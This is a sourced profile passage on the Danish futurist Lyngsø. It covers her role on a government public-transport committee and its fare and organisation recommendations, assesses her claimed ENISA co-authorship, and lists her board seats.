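Lyngsø's work on public transport is the best-documented part of her career, and the evidence comes from the Danish transport ministry (Transportministeriet) rather than from her. From May 2023 to June 2025 she was one of nine people appointed to the government's expert committee on public transport (Ekspertudvalg om kollektiv mobilitet i hele Danmark). The ministry published the committee's membership, terms of reference and reports.

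### The transport committee

In December 2022 Denmark's new government promised a committee to propose a better structure for bus services in towns and remote areas. The terms of reference, Transportministeriet's *Kommissorium for ekspertudvalg om kollektiv mobilitet i hele Danmark* (2023), describe a possible downward spiral in which falling passenger numbers lead to worse service, which drives away more passengers. They also required the committee's recommendations to fit within existing budgets.

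The ministry introduced the members at a press conference on 25 May 2023, with slides titled *Ekspertudvalg om kollektiv mobilitet i hele Danmark* (Transportministeriet, 2023). Lyngsø was the only futurist among them. Helga Theil Thomsen, traffic and planning director at the Danish Road Directorate, chaired the committee. Three members came from regional transport companies: Eskil Thuesen of Movia, Nicolai Bernt Sørensen of Nordjyllands Trafikselskab and Carsten Hyldborg Jensen, the retired director of FynBus. Alexander Høst Frederiksen had co-founded the bike-sharing company Donkey Republic, and Maria Wass-Danielsen was a partner at the consultancy Urban Creators. Ditte Bendix Lanng taught at Aalborg University, and Mogens Fosgerau was a professor of economics at the University of Copenhagen.

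That was probably why the ministry wanted her. The terms of reference required the committee to consider future trends in transport, and its final report lists knowledge of such trends among the members' skills.

The committee had three tasks. It first mapped people's transport needs and drew up a catalogue of new services, which it finished in May 2024. It was then supposed to study fares and finances, and then how the sector was organised. But in September 2024 the ministry asked for models for organising the sector by the turn of the year, so the committee did that part early and finished it in January 2025. Fosgerau left in March, three months before the report on fares was ready.

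The committee delivered its final recommendations on 26 June 2025, according to a memo (*Notat*) from Denmark's Capital Region (Region Hovedstaden). This was about half a year after the original deadline. Lyngsø's profile still lists the appointment among her current roles, although the committee has finished its work.

### What the committee recommended

The final report is Transportministeriet's *Anbefalinger om den lokale kollektive transport i Danmark* (2025). In 2023 almost 70% of Danes could reach a town of at least 10,000 people by public transport within half an hour on a weekday morning. But about 180,000 people had no station or stop within 2.8 kilometres. The committee expected passenger numbers in small towns and the countryside to fall further, partly because fewer children and young people will live there. It made six recommendations:

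1. Create a connected main network of frequent buses and trains, with clear quality standards.
2. Replace fixed routes in rural areas with more flexible transport that runs when people need it.
3. Make it easy to change between types of transport, so that passengers experience a single system.
4. Make fares easier to find and understand, and help public transport compete with the car.
5. Use innovation and systematic data collection to renew the service.
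6. Change the financial and legal conditions so that transport companies can set priorities and invest for the long term.

Rural passengers would probably notice the flexible transport most. In Haslev, a town on Zealand, Movia replaced three bus routes with small buses that people order through an app. After five months, the service carried about 100 passengers a day, as the old routes had. More young people were using it, while older people were more hesitant. In a survey, 93% of users were satisfied or very satisfied, but this excludes people who had stopped taking the bus.

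The committee did not choose a single way to organise the sector. It wanted one body to be responsible for the main network, and thought this would work best if the state took over most of the regions' tasks. It also wanted more business experience on the boards of transport companies, and for that it preferred a different model with new, independent mobility companies. Politicians would have to decide which aim mattered more.

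### Cheaper long trips, dearer short ones

The choice over fares was even harder, because lowering them for long trips meant raising them for short ones. Public transport typically competes with the car on long trips, whereas many people could walk or cycle a short one. Cheaper long trips would therefore persuade some drivers to take the bus or train. The committee had no extra money to spend, so higher fares on short trips would have to make up the lost revenue. The committee calls this a flatter price curve, since the fare rises less with distance.

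The committee presented four fare models. The one that changes least keeps the present zones and raises the price of a two-zone trip by 25%, for example from 24 to 30 kroner. The other models redraw the zones, and one of them replaces nearly 1,000 zones with seven.

The committee calculated that all four models would increase public transport's market share without a larger subsidy in the long run. But a flatter curve would hit people on low incomes harder than others, partly because people with higher incomes drive more.

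The committee proposed to soften the effect by phasing in the new fares and giving discounts to groups such as children, young people and possibly the elderly. These groups are defined by age rather than income, so a low-paid cleaner aged 40 who takes a short bus ride to work would pay the higher fare without a discount. The committee also suggested a general youth discount of, say, 25%, which could be funded by slightly higher fares for other groups. The cleaner would then pay a little more still. The committee accepted that discounts could only limit the problem.

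### AI in the transport report

The report covers AI only briefly. The committee mentions AI-based decision tools, along with digital twins (computer models of a real system), as something better data would make possible, but does not explain which decisions the tools would support. It is more specific about passengers, recommending that transport companies improve customer service with, for example, personal AI agents that help people plan, buy and complete journeys. An agent would adapt to its user's habits and suggest a better route when traffic changes.

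This resembles the AI butler that Lyngsø forecast for 2025, but the committee wrote the report collectively and no source credits the proposal to her. The proposal was probably a minor point for the committee. The slides for its later briefing to parliament, also titled *Anbefalinger om den lokale kollektive transport i Danmark* (Ekspertudvalg om kollektiv mobilitet i hele Danmark, 2025), cover the same recommendation without mentioning AI agents.

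The committee paid more attention to who would control the technology. Denmark's transport companies are developing a national app for planning and paying for all kinds of journeys. The committee warned that the app's operator might favour its own transport over users' needs, make it hard for competitors to join and leave people unsure who controls their data. Anyone who builds the AI agents will face the same problems, because choosing a route also means choosing which company gets the passenger.

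### What the government has done since

The transport minister sent the material to parliament's transport committee on 1 July 2025. In the accompanying letter from Transportministeriet (2025), he offered to present it with Thomsen on 2 September, the date on the slides. No later government decision to adopt any of the fare or organisation models has been found.

The government had already started to support on-demand transport in rural areas. It published a plan for rural districts in August 2024, three months after the committee finished its catalogue of new services, and the first grants followed in February 2025. Nordjyllands Trafikselskab received 10.8 million kroner to test a new platform for on-demand buses, and Midttrafik, the transport company in central Jutland, received 3.7 million for a similar project. The committee's advice may have led to the grants, but the timing alone does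 not show that it did.

The government seems not to have followed the committee's proposal on fares. The committee, which had to stay within existing budgets, had suggested a youth discount of about a quarter. By July 2026 the government had a plan for free trains and buses, which would mainly benefit young people in cities, according to Fogde (2026) in *Nu afsløres en voldsom skævhed i Frederiksens store plan*, an article in the newspaper Jyllands-Posten.

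In September 2026 the business organisation Dansk Erhverv demanded a mobility reform with more and better public transport. *Beregning* (From, 2026), in the same newspaper, reports that the transport minister welcomed the proposal. The government has probably not yet decided on most of the committee's advice, since Dansk Erhverv would have had less reason to ask for a reform if the government had already carried out the one the committee proposed.

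### The ENISA study

According to Lyngsø's current profile, she also "co-authored Cyber Threat 2030" for ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity. The title almost certainly refers to *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, a study ENISA carried out in 2022 and updated in 2024.

ENISA does not list Lyngsø as an author of either edition of its report on cybersecurity threats for 2030. The March 2023 edition names two ENISA staff members and four consultants from Detecon. The update, *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024), also credits two consultancies, 4CF and PwC.

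Both editions thank an expert working group, which is where Lyngsø most likely took part. The group's terms of reference, ENISA's *Foresight on Emerging and Future Cybersecurity Challenges* (2021), called for skills in fields such as futures studies and strategic foresight. Members advised ENISA on its methods and scenarios and reviewed its reports. An earlier report on methods, *Foresight Challenges* (Mattioli, Malatras and colleagues, 2021), draws on interviews with 16 unnamed experts from nine EU countries, 15 of whom belonged to the group.

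Lyngsø may have belonged to this group or attended a workshop, but ENISA's published credits confirm neither. The European Commission's 1999 scenario paper, by contrast, thanked her by name even though she worked on it as a trainee. If a membership list shows that she was in the group, it would support saying she contributed to the study, but the available evidence is too weak to say she "co-authored" it.

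The study used methods similar to those in the rest of her career. Researchers collected political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental trends, and experts discussed them in workshops. The experts then looked for threats in five scenarios for 2030 and scored the threats they found. ENISA describes this as an eight-month exercise. It produced a list of 21 threats, in which attacks on software that many other programs depend on ranked first and AI abuse ranked tenth.

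The update used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. ENISA invited 33 experts. Twenty-four took part in autumn 2023, and 13 completed the whole survey and added comments. ENISA ranked the threats by multiplying their average scores for impact and likelihood. Software dependencies stayed first with 17.71, and AI abuse rose to ninth with 13.22. In its announcement, *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats*, ENISA links this rise to the spread of AI models and people's growing reliance on them.

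A separate threat, AI "disrupting/enhancing" cyberattacks, ranked only 16th. AI systems were far weaker at hacking in 2023 than they are now, so that ranking is a poor guide to the present danger.

Like the swipes in Future Navigator's app, the scores measure what participants believe. But Mattioli and Malatras also published the scores, the number of experts and a measure of how much the experts agreed, so outsiders can see that the ranking of threats to the European Union is based on the views of two dozen people.

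### Boards, councils and panels

Future Navigator's profile of Lyngsø lists five other current seats. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, lists a sixth.

| Body | Lyngsø's role | Source | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for an Age-Friendly Denmark | Member | Future Navigator | Not given |
| FDM, a Danish motoring organisation | Member of its expert panel on the future of mobility | Future Navigator | Not given |
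| SIXT, a car-rental company | Board member | Future Navigator | Not given |
| Copenhagen Business Academy | Board member | Future Navigator | Not given |
| Folkemødet, a democracy festival on the island of Bornholm | Board member | Future Navigator | Not given |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Member of its advisory board | Lifeboat Foundation | Not given |

Only the last of these listings, the Lifeboat Foundation's, comes from the body itself. It still lists Lyngsø as managing partner of her firm, so the page is probably some years old. The source for the other five seats is her own firm's profile. They are plausible, because the profile is right that the government appointed her to the transport committee, but its ENISA claim is a reason to want confirmation. The profile also does not specify whether her SIXT seat is on the board of the German parent company or of a Danish business.

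No evidence has turned up that she previously held a board seat at Specialisterne, a Danish company that helps autistic people into work. Her current profile doesn't mention one.

The missing dates matter most for her seats at SIXT and FDM, because Lyngsø advised the government on how to attract people from cars to public transport, while SIXT rents out cars and FDM represents motorists. The ministry introduced her only as a futurist and the founder of Future Navigator. If she already held either seat before June 2025, the committee's report should ideally have mentioned it, as it did her colleagues' jobs at bus companies. Nothing suggests that either organisation influenced the advice, much of which aimed to get people out of their cars.
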